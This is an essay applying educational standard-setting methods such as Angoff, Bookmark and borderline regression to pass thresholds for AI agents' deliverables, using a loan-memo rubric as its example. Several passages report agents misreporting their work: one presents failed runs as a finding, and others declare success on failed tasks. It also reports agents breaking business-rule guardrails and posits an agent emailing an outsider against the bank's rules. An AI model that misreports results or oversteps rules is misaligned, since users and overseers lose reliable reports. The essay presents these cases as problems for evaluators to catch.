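Epoch AI has applied the employer's standard to its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The rubric uses the same items Epoch would use to evaluate a human employee, and a score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In the October 2026 round, which covered six models and 11 tasks, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

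Hong and colleagues call such a score "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. They add that a score of 65 percent does not mean that an agent is 65 percent of the way to automating the job, because it may have met the easier items. For example, agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

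*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, a difference that does not show up in a count of passed tasks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level on one task, the analysis of a data center. With the same cut score, their work passed when Epoch compared it with what it expects of a contractor and failed when Epoch compared it with what it expects of an employee.

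The result answers Epoch's own question well, because Epoch knows what it expects of its staff. It is weaker evidence about other employers. One reason to be careful even with the headline result is that colleagues revise human drafts too. Ho mentions that he usually gets many comments on his articles, and METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had once merged. If employees' first drafts would also fall short of 100 percent, the rubric describes a finished product more than what Epoch expects a colleague to hand in. Grading some of those drafts blind would settle whether they do fall short.

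The other reason is that Epoch removes tasks that AI can do. By October it had dropped a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch thus found the agent useful for charts before it was fully reliable. Because such tasks are removed, a count of zero passes applies to the tasks that remain.

### Good work with one fatal error

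In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce) too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. The agent then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who trusted that finding would be worse off than one who had no report, even if the rest of the report were excellent.

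A compensatory rule can pass a report that contains a fatal error, and a longer rubric makes this more likely. With 50 equal criteria, a report that fails only one scores 98 out of 100 and passes at any cut score up to 98. A mandatory criterion solves the problem if someone foresaw the error when writing the rubric, but nobody can list every fatal error in advance.

One way around this is a veto that does not depend on the list. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes such a rule for a benchmark of 120 legal tasks, developed with the legal AI company Harvey. Three judges grade each deliverable on every criterion, and a separate check compares it with the source documents. Work that meets all the criteria still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented claim that matters. The rule therefore depends on how "material" is defined. An error could reasonably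 count as material if correcting it would change what the reader does next. Under that definition, the loan memo would fail for the missing leases if they affect the decision to lend, but not for a wrong page number.

### A flaw the client can fix in five minutes

Making every criterion mandatory is too strict here, because a good memo would fail over a misspelled company name. A compensatory rule suits small flaws better, especially if the points reflect how long each flaw takes to fix. Still, forty flaws at five minutes each add up to three hours and twenty minutes of repairs, and an analyst facing that much work may prefer to rewrite the memo, as Ho did with his article.

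A light-edits standard should count the time a person needs to check the work as well as the time to correct it. Someone who knows that the leases are missing from the debt total can add them in five minutes, but discovering that they are missing means reading the notes to the accounts. Agents' own reports are little help in finding such errors. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which covers office tasks across several apps, cites an analysis of three models in which the agent had declared success in 72 to 91 percent of its failures.

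Partial credit is a poor substitute for that estimate. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes results from OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents operate a computer. Claude Opus 4.8, in the strongest setup tested at the time, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks when only full success counted, and averaged 54.8 percent with partial credit. If completed tasks earn full credit, the average for the remaining 79.4 percent is

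(54.8 − 20.6) / 0.794 ≈ 43 percent

On average, then, the failed tasks earned less than half the credit. Few of them can have been five minutes from completion, unless the last step carried most of the points. Zapier reports partial credit as a diagnostic and leaves it out of its headline score.

### A correct result by forbidden means

Suppose an agent writes a flawless loan memo but checks the sales forecast by emailing the applicant's largest customer. The bank's rules forbid telling outsiders about a loan application. Nothing in the memo reveals the email, so graders can't detect the violation with a rubric that covers only the memo.

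Many automatic graders have the same limitation. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of tasks in fields such as human resources and customer service, grades the final state of the databases and ignores the steps (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench also grades final states, in 657 tasks across 40 simulated apps, but it includes guardrails that represent business rules. Every model the firm tested at launch broke some of these guardrails (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 15.0 objectives per violation, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 13.5.

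That ratio is useful for comparing agents, but as a pass rule it would be compensatory, since an agent could make up for a violation by completing more objectives. At 15 objectives per violation, an agent doing jobs with five objectives each would break a rule about once every three jobs. A bank does not let its staff offset violations by completing more work. Compliance therefore has to be a mandatory criterion, and the grader needs a record of the agent's actions to apply it. The criterion should also cover every attempt, including those the agent abandoned, because writing a better memo on the second attempt does not undo the email sent during the first.

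### A draft that needs one round of feedback

Whether such a draft should pass depends on who gives the feedback. Ho's forty comments took a person's time, so the resulting article was the joint work of an agent and an editor. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, recent runs of the Remote Labor Index use a second AI agent to review the output as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it. No person has to help, so it is fair to treat the two agents as one system and the revised version as its single attempt, as long as the reviewing agent cannot see the professional's deliverable.

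Retries without feedback are a different matter. Snorkel AI, a data company, scores one of its agent benchmarks by "pass@5", which conventionally means that at least one of five attempts must succeed. In Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, another data company counts a task as reliably solved only if all five attempts succeed. For an agent with a 70 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, the difference is enormous:

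- at least one success in five: 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8 percent
- five successes in five: 0.7^5, or 17 percent

Scoring an agent on the best of five attempts makes sense if the user can easily recognize the good one, for instance by running reliable tests. If nobody checks the work before it is used, the first attempt needs to succeed nearly every time. An employer's standard would probably allow one attempt, plus whatever review a human colleague's work would get.

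### Who sets the standard

Anna would probably have been satisfied with the agent's answer, because she did not know about the deadline. Clients know what they need the work for, but they can miss flaws that an expert would see at once. Experts, however, may insist on conventions that make no difference to the client. Sometimes the people harmed are neither clients nor experts. If a faulty memo leads the bank to refuse a sound loan, it harms the applicant, who never saw the memo.

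Richard Jaeger, a specialist in standard setting, thought a panel should ideally sample every population with a legitimate interest in the outcome. Others would admit only experts. As a compromise, Cizek proposes a panel of people who have such an interest and also know the subject and the candidates.

Jaeger's method of 1982 keeps the groups of judges separate. For each test question, judges decide whether every examinee should be able to answer it correctly. They then see the other judges' answers and data on how examinees performed, and can change their answers. A judge's standard is the number of questions that judge marked "yes". The organizers take the median within each group, and Jaeger suggests using the lowest of these medians as the pass mark.

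For the loan memo, the question would be whether every acceptable memo must meet a given criterion. With 10 points for each "yes", three groups of five judges might produce these invented results:

| Group | Judges' pass marks | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Credit analysts | 60, 70, 70, 80, 90 | 70 |
| Committee members | 80, 80, 90, 90, 100 | 90 |
| Loan applicants | 60, 80, 80, 90, 90 | 80 |

Jaeger's rule gives a cut score of 70, while the median of all fifteen judges is 80. The memo without the leases scores 90, so it passes even with the committee members' median as the cut score, and it would still pass if all fifteen judges had said that the debt total must be right. An evaluator using the method should therefore keep the judges' answers for each criterion, and make a criterion mandatory when nearly everyone in every group considers it necessary.

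As Cizek points out, taking the lowest median also treats a false fail as worse than a false pass. That is defensible for a school competency test, where a false fail can hold back a capable student. The highest median is easier to defend for the bank, because wrongly rejecting an agent's memo wastes a few hours of an analyst's time, while wrongly accepting one could cost the bank the loan.

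## Setting the threshold by judging the task

An evaluator who has written a rubric for the loan memo but has no memos to look at yet can still set a pass threshold with a task-centred method. Judges go through the criteria one at a time and say how a barely acceptable memo would do on each. In Jaeger's method, they decide whether every acceptable memo must meet the criterion. In Angoff's, the most widely used task-centred method, they estimate the probability that a barely acceptable memo would meet it.

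### The Angoff method

An Angoff panel first agrees on a description of borderline performance and practises on a few questions. Each judge then works alone, estimating for every question what share of borderline candidates would answer it correctly. Many organizers make this easier by asking judges to picture 100 such candidates and say how many would get the question right. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these scores across judges is the recommended cut score.

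Panels usually go through the questions at least twice. Between rounds the judges see each other's estimates, discuss them, and often get data on how many real examinees answered each question correctly. Cizek reproduces the ratings of 13 judges on ten questions. Their individual cut scores ranged from 57 to 82 percent in the first round and from 63 to 79 percent in the second. The most lenient judge first expected only 30 of 100 borderline candidates to get one of the questions right, then raised this to 60. The panel's cut score rose only from 72.6 to 73.8 percent, so a candidate needed eight correct answers out of ten in both rounds.

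For the loan memo, suppose that five credit officers picture 100 memos that are only just good enough and estimate how many would meet each criterion. These invented figures are their averages after the second round:

| Criterion | Memos in 100 that meet it |
|---|---|
| 8. Recommendation follows from the figures | 95 |
| 1. Revenue and profit match the accounts | 95 |
| 3. Ratio of profit to interest is correct | 90 |
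| 4. Forecast covers the full term | 85 |
| 5. Assumptions appear in the memo | 80 |
| 10. Memo fits on two pages | 75 |
| 2. Debt total includes the leases | 70 |
| 6. Forecast tested against a fall in sales | 65 |
| 7. Dependence on the largest customer | 55 |
| 9. Each figure carries a reference | 50 |

As proportions, the estimates add up to 7.6 criteria, so the cut score is 76 points. Scores on this rubric come in steps of 10, so a memo must meet eight criteria to pass. Cizek advises rounding up, because a candidate just below the cut score has not reached it. Rounding down to seven would raise a borderline memo's chance of passing from about 55 percent to about 81 percent, if meeting one criterion has no bearing on meeting another.

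The estimates also show how much a conjunctive rule demands. Under the same assumption of independence, the chance that a borderline memo meets all ten criteria is the product of the ten proportions:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.50 ≈ 0.05

An all-criteria rule would therefore fail about 95 of every 100 memos that the panel considers just good enough. The criteria are probably linked, since an agent that reads the accounts carefully will tend to meet several of them, and this makes a perfect score more likely. But the chance of a perfect score can't exceed 50 percent, because only half of the borderline memos meet the criterion on references.

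### Predictions and requirements

The panel's figure of 70 for the lease obligations conflicts with the bank's descriptor. Under the descriptor, a memo that omits the leases is unacceptable, so all 100 borderline memos should include them. The credit officers presumably said 70 because they know how easily people overlook the notes to the accounts, and so predicted what weak memos would include instead of stating what an acceptable memo needs.

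In *Angoff anchor statements*, Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017) see this as a general fault in the question that panels answer. They argue that judges should consider how important something is to achieve rather than how difficult it is, and what all candidates should achieve rather than what a subgroup would. They would ask judges for the "minimum acceptable performance by every candidate" on each question.

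If the credit officers follow this advice, their figures for criteria 1, 2, 3 and 8 go up to 100. The total rises to 8.1 and the cut score to 81, so a memo now needs to meet nine criteria. The memo without the leases meets nine, so it still passes. To fail the memo, the evaluator has to take the four indispensable criteria out of the sum and make them mandatory, as with Jaeger's method. The other six add up to 4.1, so a memo would need to meet all four mandatory criteria and five of the other six, and the memo without the leases would fail because it misses a mandatory one.

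### How many judges

Say that the five credit officers' own totals, before averaging, were 70, 74, 76, 78 and 82. Their standard deviation is 4.5 points. The standard error of the average, which estimates how much the cut score would vary from one panel to the next, is

4.5 / √5 ≈ 2.0

With only five judges, the 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.8 standard errors to either side, from about 70 to 82. This uncertainty has little effect on this rubric, because cut scores above 70 and up to 80 all require eight criteria, and only those above 80 require nine. On a rubric with a hundred small criteria, many more results would depend on which five people the bank asked.

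The formula assumes that the judges are a random sample and work independently. Cizek points out that panels often violate this assumption, and judges who have just spent an hour discussing each other's estimates are certainly not independent. The standard error of two points is therefore optimistic.

It is also optimistic because real judges can be much further apart. *Applying the Bookmark method to medical education* (2013) compared several standard-setting methods on a practical test of aseptic technique, which is closer to a rubric-scored deliverable than a multiple-choice test is. The Angoff cut score was 62 percent, with a standard deviation of 18 points. If 18 points is the spread between judges, five such judges would give the memo's cut score a standard error of 8 points and an interval from 54 to 98.

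*Insights into the Angoff method* (Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016) used simulated panels to work out how many judges are enough. It recommends about 15 judges for a test of 80 or more questions, but at least 20 for a test with fewer than 15 questions, because a short test has fewer questions across which errors can cancel out. The memo has only ten criteria, so the recommendation of at least 20 applies. If 20 judges' scores varied as much as the credit officers' did, the standard error would fall to 1.0 and the interval would narrow to between 74 and 78.

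Shulruf and colleagues also conclude that a second round is redundant unless the judges get new data. That may be too strong for real panels, where discussion can reveal that a judge misread a criterion.

### Ebel, Nedelsky and yes-or-no judgements

Robert Ebel's method of 1972 asks judges to sort the questions before estimating anything. They rate each question as easy, medium or hard, and as essential, important, acceptable or questionable. Then they estimate how borderline candidates would do on each combination, such as "important and medium", instead of on each question. The cut score is the average of these estimates, weighted by the number of questions in each combination. For the memo, a panel might find four criteria essential and easy (95 percent), four important and medium (75 percent), and two acceptable and hard (40 percent):

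(4 × 95 + 4 × 75 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 76

According to Cizek, critics ask why a test should contain questions of doubtful relevance at all. For a new agent rubric, this is a reason to use the method, since it draws attention to criteria that the evaluator should delete. Another criticism is that judges may have trouble separating difficulty from relevance.

Nedelsky's method works only for multiple-choice questions. Judges cross out the options that his borderline "F-D student" would reject. If three of five options remain, the student has a one in three (0.33) chance of guessing correctly, and 50 such questions give a cut score of 16.5, or 17 after rounding up. A question's value can be 1/2, when two options remain, or 1, when only the right answer does, but nothing in between. Judges rarely choose 1, which may explain why Nedelsky cut scores are often lower than others. The method can't be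 used for a loan memo, which has no options to cross out.

The Yes/No method is James Impara and Barbara Plake's 1990s revival of Angoff's original version, in which judges answer only yes or no for each question. Cizek and colleagues describe a comparison in which it gave a similar cut score to the usual Angoff procedure, the judges found it easier, and their ratings varied less. But in a later comparison by other researchers, Yes/No ratings varied more.

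The Yes/No method could give the memo a cut score of 90 or 100 instead of 76. If every judge shared the panel's average estimates, nine criteria would get a "yes" because the judges would expect more than half of borderline memos to meet them, and the tenth could go either way. The method in effect rounds each estimate to 0% or 100%, which raises the cut score when most criteria are easy and lowers it when most are hard.

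Cizek and colleagues describe an extended Angoff method for graded components, in which judges estimate how many points borderline work would earn. EverydayBench's components are scored from 1 to 5, so its designers could use this method to replace the 85 percent threshold with one based on judgements about each task.

### The Bookmark method

The Bookmark method, introduced in 1996, spares judges from estimating dozens of probabilities. The organizers first give the test to real examinees, calculate each question's difficulty, and print the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest. A judge reads from the front and places a marker where a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly drops below a fixed level, called the response probability, which is usually 67 percent.

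Turning the marker into a cut score requires a model of how ability and difficulty produce right answers. In the Rasch model, the simplest in common use, both are numbers on the same scale:

P(correct) = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance. For a 67 percent chance, the gap must be ln(0.67 / 0.33), or 0.708. The ability at the cut score is therefore

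ability = difficulty + 0.708

where the difficulty is that of the last question before the marker. Averaging over the judges gives the panel's cut score on the ability scale, and the model then converts it to points.

Suppose many agents have written the loan memo and the evaluator has calculated the difficulties below, which are again invented. "Ability" here means the quality of a memo. A judge decides that a borderline memo has at least a 67 percent chance of keeping to two pages but less than a 67 percent chance of including the leases. The cut is an ability of 0.2 + 0.708 = 0.908, and the last column shows the chance of meeting each criterion at that ability.

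| Criterion, easiest first | Difficulty | Chance at ability 0.908 |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Recommendation | −2.0 | 95% |
| 1. Revenue and profit | −1.5 | 92% |
| 3. Ratio | −1.0 | 87% |
| 4. Forecast term | −0.6 | 82% |
| 5. Assumptions | −0.2 | 75% |
| 10. Two pages | 0.2 | 67% |
| 2. Leases | 0.6 | 58% |
| 6. Fall in sales | 1.0 | 48% |
| 7. Largest customer | 1.5 | 36% |
| 9. References | 2.0 | 25% |

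The chances add up to 6.6 criteria, so the cut score is 66 points and a memo needs seven criteria to pass. The cut score differs from 60, even with the marker after the sixth criterion, because a borderline memo sometimes misses the easy criteria and sometimes meets the hard ones. The difference can be large on longer tests. On a 50-point British reading test for 11-year-olds, none of the 12 judges put the marker past the sixth page of the booklet, yet the cut score was about 15 (Cizek and colleagues).

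Specialists disagree about the 67 percent. One researcher cited by Cizek and colleagues prefers 50 percent for the Rasch model, because the ability at the cut then equals the question's difficulty. In principle the choice should not matter, because judges using 50 percent would place their markers further on. In the table, a judge with the same borderline memo in mind would go one criterion further, to the leases, because the memo's chance of meeting the criterion on the fall in sales is below 50 percent. The ability at the cut would then be 0.6, which gives a threshold of 61 points instead of 66. The threshold changes even though the judge's standard has not, because no criterion has a difficulty between 0.6 and 1.0 where the judge could place the marker to match that standard.

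Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, identifies such gaps and judges' inconsistent ratings as sources of bias in both Angoff and Bookmark cut scores. Using data from a pilot for the US school assessment in mathematics, he found the bias was more of a concern in the early rounds. It could greatly change how many students passed under a single judge's cut score, but usually had little effect under the panel's. Ten criteria leave much wider gaps than a full-length examination does.

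An ordered list gives the cut score a meaning, because a reader can see at once what the standard requires. Stone (1995), in *Standard Setting Methods*, complains that Angoff panels break content into "hundreds of contentless score fractions". In his own example, from a health-care certification test, the judges drew a line across a map of the questions arranged by difficulty. Routine patient care and basic anatomy were below the line, while drug dosage calculations and new medical advances were above it.

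Judges can use such a list badly, though. Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*, tested whether Bookmark panels reach the same cut score with easier and harder booklets. The cut scores shifted substantially with the difficulty of the booklet, although judges should have been able to keep them the same by placing the marker nearer the front of a harder booklet. A plausible explanation is that judges are guided partly by how far they have got in the booklet, as well as by what the questions demand.

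### Whether judges can make these estimates

Every method described so far, apart from Jaeger's, requires judges to know how borderline candidates would do. In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) tested whether 26 sixth-grade teachers could predict how their own students, 724 in all, would do on each question of a district-wide 50-question science test. The teachers should have been better at this than most panels, because they had taught these children. Their estimates were not very accurate for the whole group, and were less accurate for the borderline students.

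An earlier study by the same researchers found that teachers could rank questions by difficulty very well but could not accurately estimate how many students would answer them correctly. The second ability matters more for an Angoff panel. Judges who rank the memo's criteria perfectly but are 10 points too optimistic about each will set the cut score 10 points too high.

Earlier research, cited by Tavakol and colleagues in the study below, also found that judges overestimate how well students do on hard questions and underestimate how well they do on easy ones. These errors partly cancel out on a balanced test, but the cut score would be too low for a rubric of mostly easy criteria and too high for one of mostly hard criteria. Agent benchmarks often keep hard tasks and drop those that agents have mastered, so their cut scores would tend to be too high.

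Evidence of this kind led the National Academy of Education to argue in 1993 that the Angoff method depends on judgements that are "virtually impossible to make". It recommended that officials stop using the method, or any other based on judging questions, to set achievement levels. Defenders replied that no other method seemed "as easy to use, as technically sound, and as well researched", and most British medical schools have continued to use it for their final examinations. The defenders' reply is a good reason to keep the method until there is something better, but it doesn't answer the objection that judges can't make the judgements it requires.

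Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023), in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, examined the objection for individual judges. Eight clinical academics at the University of Nottingham rated two 90-question tests taken by 358 final-year medical students. The judges saw no data on how the students had done. For each judge, the researchers found the ability level at which a student would be expected to earn that judge's total. They then used the students' answers to calculate the chance that a student of this ability would get each question right, and compared that chance with the judge's estimate.

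The judges' estimates were off by 0.14 on average. Their consistency averaged 0.78 on one test and 0.79 on the other, on an index where 1 is perfect, and the researchers consider this fairly consistent. But some individual estimates were far off. One judge gave borderline students an 80 percent chance of answering one question correctly, while the model's estimate was 31 percent. Another judge estimated 75 percent for the same question, compared with 36 percent from the model.

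The eight judges' average estimates correlated strongly with the calculated chances, at 0.83 and 0.84. Individual judges may do much worse. The paper prints two judges' estimates for 20 of the questions on the first test, and in this small sample the correlation is about 0.1 for one judge and close to zero for the other.

For the memo, an error of 0.14 on every criterion would shift a judge's cut score by 14 points if all the errors went the same way, but typically by only 4 or 5 points if their directions were random. The Nottingham study cannot show which is more realistic, because it took each judge's ability level from the judge's own total, so the errors on single questions had to balance out. A panel that was far too strict overall could still have scored well on consistency.

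Judges' own knowledge affects their estimates too. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions before rating them. The judges gave significantly lower estimates for the questions they had got wrong. A credit officer who would have missed the leases will probably expect borderline memos to miss them as well.

### The effect of showing judges real results

The usual remedy for poor estimates is to show the judges how examinees performed. *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and Baldwin, 2009) reports that experts have considerable difficulty without such data. Some specialists consider this a fatal flaw of the method, while others think it is appropriate for experts to combine the data with their own judgement.

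Judges may just copy the data they are given. In one experiment, organizers randomly gave some judges a breakdown of the answers examinees had chosen, and gave others the same breakdown plus plots of how stronger and weaker examinees had done. The judges with the plots ended up much closer to the real results. The plots may have helped them judge better, or the judges may have relied on the data instead of their own judgement.

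*Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, a study of the membership examination of Britain's Royal Colleges of Physicians, cites research in which judgements made without data were "close to being random", and research suggesting that judges who see data rely on it too much. The first finding is hard to reconcile with the high correlations from Nottingham, where the judges also had no data. Averaging over eight judges may explain part of the difference.

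The physicians' examination had changed from a partly Angoff-based procedure to statistical equating, which sets a new pass mark at the same level of ability as an earlier one without needing a new panel each time. The equated standard had higher predictive validity than the Angoff-based one. People still have to set the original standard before equating can be used. Equating would be a sensible way to keep the threshold from drifting on a benchmark that adds new tasks every few months, provided that enough of the old tasks remain in use.

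Feedback and discussion also move the cut score. In pooled results from about thirty years of Angoff studies, cut scores tended to fall when judges saw how examinees did and to rise when judges discussed their estimates. Panels that worked from a common definition of the borderline candidate and then discussed their estimates set the highest cut scores on average and agreed most. An evaluator should therefore decide on the rounds and the data before the panel meets. Otherwise the organizers could lower the threshold by showing the judges disappointing results.

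### Language models as Angoff judges

Recruiting 20 qualified judges is expensive, and language models are a possible substitute. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten faculty members at a medical school in Dubai with five models. Both panels rated 120 four-option questions from a second-year examination in basic medical sciences. The faculty members had two hours of training and saw the students' past grades. The models received the same grades, the training slides and the correct answers in a standard prompt. Nobody discussed the questions between ratings.

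The two panels reached almost the same cut score, 69.13 percent for the faculty and 68.94 percent for the models. After Kassab and colleagues lowered both scores by one standard error of measurement, the same 52 of the 73 students passed under each. The models agreed with each other about the overall level more than the faculty did. Individual cut scores ranged from 66 to 72 percent among the models and from 59 to 81 percent among the faculty. Differences between judges in overall strictness accounted for 2.6 percent of the variance in the models' ratings and 16.4 percent in the faculty's.

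The panels' cut scores matched closely, but the panels evidently disagreed a good deal about which questions were hard, and these disagreements cancelled out in the average. Kassab and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of −2.21 to 2.91 points for the average difference between the panels. With 120 questions, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 14 points for the difference on single questions.

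The models' estimates correlated somewhat better than the faculty's did with the share of students who answered each question correctly (0.55 against 0.44). But Kassab and colleagues did not test whether this difference is statistically significant, and the shares describe all 73 students, not only the borderline ones. The models also gave quite different explanations when prompted for how they had defined a borderline student. One explanation cited a range of past grades near the pass mark, while the one from MedGemma, a medical model from Google, described no student and cited only the difficulty of the questions. MedGemma's cut score, 72 percent, was still close to the others.

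Kassab and colleagues warn that the models' agreement does not mean they are accurate. Models with similar training data may share the same errors, and both panels had seen the same grades, which may have drawn their cut scores together. The researchers also ran each model only once, so nobody knows how much its ratings would change on a second run. They recommend using models to assist human judges, not replace them.

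The study used multiple-choice questions and models from before April 2026. We don't yet know whether current models can estimate how a barely acceptable loan memo would score on a rubric. The models on the panel may also be closely related to the agents being tested. If both tend to overlook the notes to the accounts, the panel may treat that omission as normal. It would be safer to have people make the estimates and use models to flag criteria where those estimates look inconsistent.

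### Borderline agents and borderline deliverables

How well these methods carry over depends heavily on whether the cut score is for one memo or a whole system. Judges can picture a single memo that is only just good enough, as the credit officers did above. Many have read such memos by junior colleagues.

For a whole benchmark, a judge would have to estimate how likely a barely acceptable agent is to complete each task. This is a strange question because agents' skills are uneven. One agent may be barely acceptable because it builds excellent forecasts but overlooks notes, and another because it reads every note but builds poor forecasts. The second is much more likely to complete a task about lease obligations described in the notes. A judge who answers "60 percent" has averaged over these very different agents, and the average may not describe any real one.

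The wording that Burr and colleagues recommend avoids this problem because it doesn't mention a borderline agent. The bank would ask its judges how often the system must do each task correctly to be worth using. They might say 95 percent for loan memos that go straight to the committee and 70 percent for first drafts that an analyst rewrites. The evaluator can then compare the agent's success rate on each kind of task with the requirement for that kind. Combining the requirements into one cut score would let a high success rate on drafts make up for unreliable memos.

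An evaluator can run twenty agents on the same task as often as the budget allows, which an examination board can't do with students. The evaluator can therefore calculate the difficulty of each criterion before any judge sees it. This would make the Bookmark method possible even for a new benchmark.

However, a Bookmark booklet needs a single order of difficulty. The Rasch model assumes that a criterion that is harder for one candidate is harder for all of them, but agents and people may well differ in what they find hard. The agent that copied an article onto a publishing platform but made up the footnotes did the tedious part well and failed at something any careful intern could do. If the order comes from agents' runs, a credit officer may find a criterion near the hard end of the list that every acceptable memo has to meet, which leaves no sensible place for the marker. Even in school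 testing, experts on one Bookmark panel disagreed with the order of the questions in their booklet.

The evaluator can check for this before convening a panel by calculating the criteria's order of difficulty separately for each family of models and, if possible, for a few dozen memos written by people. If the orders are similar, the Bookmark method is worth trying. If they differ a lot, the judges are better off rating each criterion on its own. The evaluator will also need to recalculate the orders as new models appear, because a hard criterion may become easy within months.

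Showing an Angoff panel the results of agents' runs is also risky. Suppose the credit officers learn that current agents cover the company's dependence on its largest customer in only 20 percent of memos. They may lower their estimate of 55, and with it the cut score, although the committee needs that information as much as before. The 20 percent figure comes from all the agents, good and bad, so it is a poor guide to how often a barely acceptable memo would cover the topic. Results from memos that experienced readers have classified as barely good enough would be more useful feedback.

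## Setting the threshold by judging finished work

Once agents have written some loan memos, credit officers can read them and decide which are good enough, rather than imagine a borderline memo. The evaluator can then look for the score that best separates the acceptable memos from the rest. The testing literature calls such methods examinee-centred because the judges classify students, but "work-centred" is a better name when they classify agents' deliverables.

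Cizek reports that supporters of these methods argue that judges have more practice deciding whether work is adequate than estimating probabilities. A credit officer may have no idea how many of 100 borderline memos would include the leases, but decides every week whether a memo can go to the committee.

Each method needs a rubric score and a judge's overall verdict for every deliverable. The judge should not see the score, or the verdict may just repeat it. The 1999 testing Standards, which Cizek and colleagues quote, recommend basing cut scores on "sound empirical data" about how scores relate to relevant criteria, where feasible. For the memo, the verdict of the people who will use it is an obvious criterion.

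### Contrasting groups

The contrasting groups method began in 1976 as a comparison between students who had received good teaching in a subject and students who had not. The pass mark was the score that best separated the two groups. In a version from 1982, judges who know the candidates classify each one as competent or not. The organizers then plot the percentage of competent candidates at each score, smooth the curve, and set the pass mark at the score where the curve reaches 50 percent.

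Suppose the bank collects ten memos at each of five scores and the credit officers reach these invented verdicts:

| Score | Memos | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 60 | 10 | 3 |
| 70 | 10 | 5 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |

Half of the memos are acceptable at 70 points, so the cut score is 70. A memo needs to meet seven criteria to pass, one fewer than under the Angoff panel's cut of 76.

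Poor verdicts produce a poor cut score, and Cizek wants evaluators to examine the verdicts as carefully as the test itself. If the officers had accepted four of the memos that scored 70 points, instead of five, the 50 percent point would have moved to about 72.5. Since scores come in steps of 10, the cut score would have been 80.

### Borderline group

A method from 1977 sets the pass mark at the median score of the candidates whom judges consider borderline. If the credit officers call eleven memos borderline, and these score 50, 60, 60, 70, 70, 70, 70, 80, 80, 80 and 90, the pass mark is 70. Some organizers use the mean instead. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, for example, treats the trainee doctors whom examiners rated "advanced beginner" as the borderline group and sets the pass mark at their mean score.

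The calculation is easy, but there are often too few borderline candidates to give a stable result. Definitions of "borderline" also vary, and examiners may understand the term differently, as *Borderline grades in high stakes clinical examinations* points out. Shulruf, Damodaran and colleagues (2018) write in *Enhancing the defensibility of examiners' marks in high stake OSCEs* that examiners commonly give borderline grades when they lack the information for a clear decision. The researchers propose using the rest of the examination data to reclassify each borderline grade as a pass or a fail.

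The same thing could easily happen with memos. An officer who has no time to check the debt total may call the memo borderline, whether it is excellent or useless. A separate "cannot tell" option would keep such memos out of the borderline group.

### Borderline regression

Medical schools have done much of the work on a method that uses every candidate. They test practical skills in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where students move between stations and perform a task at each, such as examining a patient. The first OSCE, in 1975, had 18 stations and two rest stops.

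*The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, a South African review, describes a method that uses two judgements from the examiner at each station. The examiner scores the candidate on a detailed checklist and gives an overall rating of whether the candidate performed like a family physician, with a middle category for borderline cases. After the examination, the organizers fit a straight line that predicts the checklist score from the rating. The predicted score at the borderline rating is the station's pass mark, and the stations' pass marks add up to the pass mark for the whole examination.

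For the memo, credit officers could rate each one from 1 to 5, where 3 means borderline. Suppose the fitted line is

score = 40 + 10 × rating

The line gives a score of 70 at a rating of 3, so the cut score is 70. Memos rated 1 or 5 also affect the cut score because they help determine the line.

The evaluator has to decide which rating counts as borderline. *Assessing the validity of an OSCE*, about an endocrinology examination, uses a six-point scale and sets the pass mark at the score that corresponds to the midpoint rating, 3.5. On the memo's line, changing the rating by half a point changes the score by five points. It is best to choose the borderline rating before anyone sees the scores, because otherwise the evaluator could easily pick one that gives a convenient cut.

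#### How many candidates it needs

*Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method*, a study from a Korean medical school, cites an example from Wood and colleagues in which only 12 of 59 examinees were borderline. The borderline group method passed 69 percent of the examinees, while borderline regression passed 92 percent. The rating scale had two borderline categories, "unsatisfactory" and "satisfactory", and all 12 were in the higher one, so their scores probably set the pass mark too high. The Korean study describes the regression result as more appropriate.

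Most studies of borderline regression have had more than 50 candidates, according to the same paper, but that number is not a tested minimum. The South African review calls the method's dependence on large numbers of candidates a key limitation, and notes that the country's postgraduate examinations often have too few.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how the number matters. If scores typically lie *s* points from the line, the standard error of the cut score is

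*s* × √(1/*n* + (*b* − *m*)² / (*n* × *v*))

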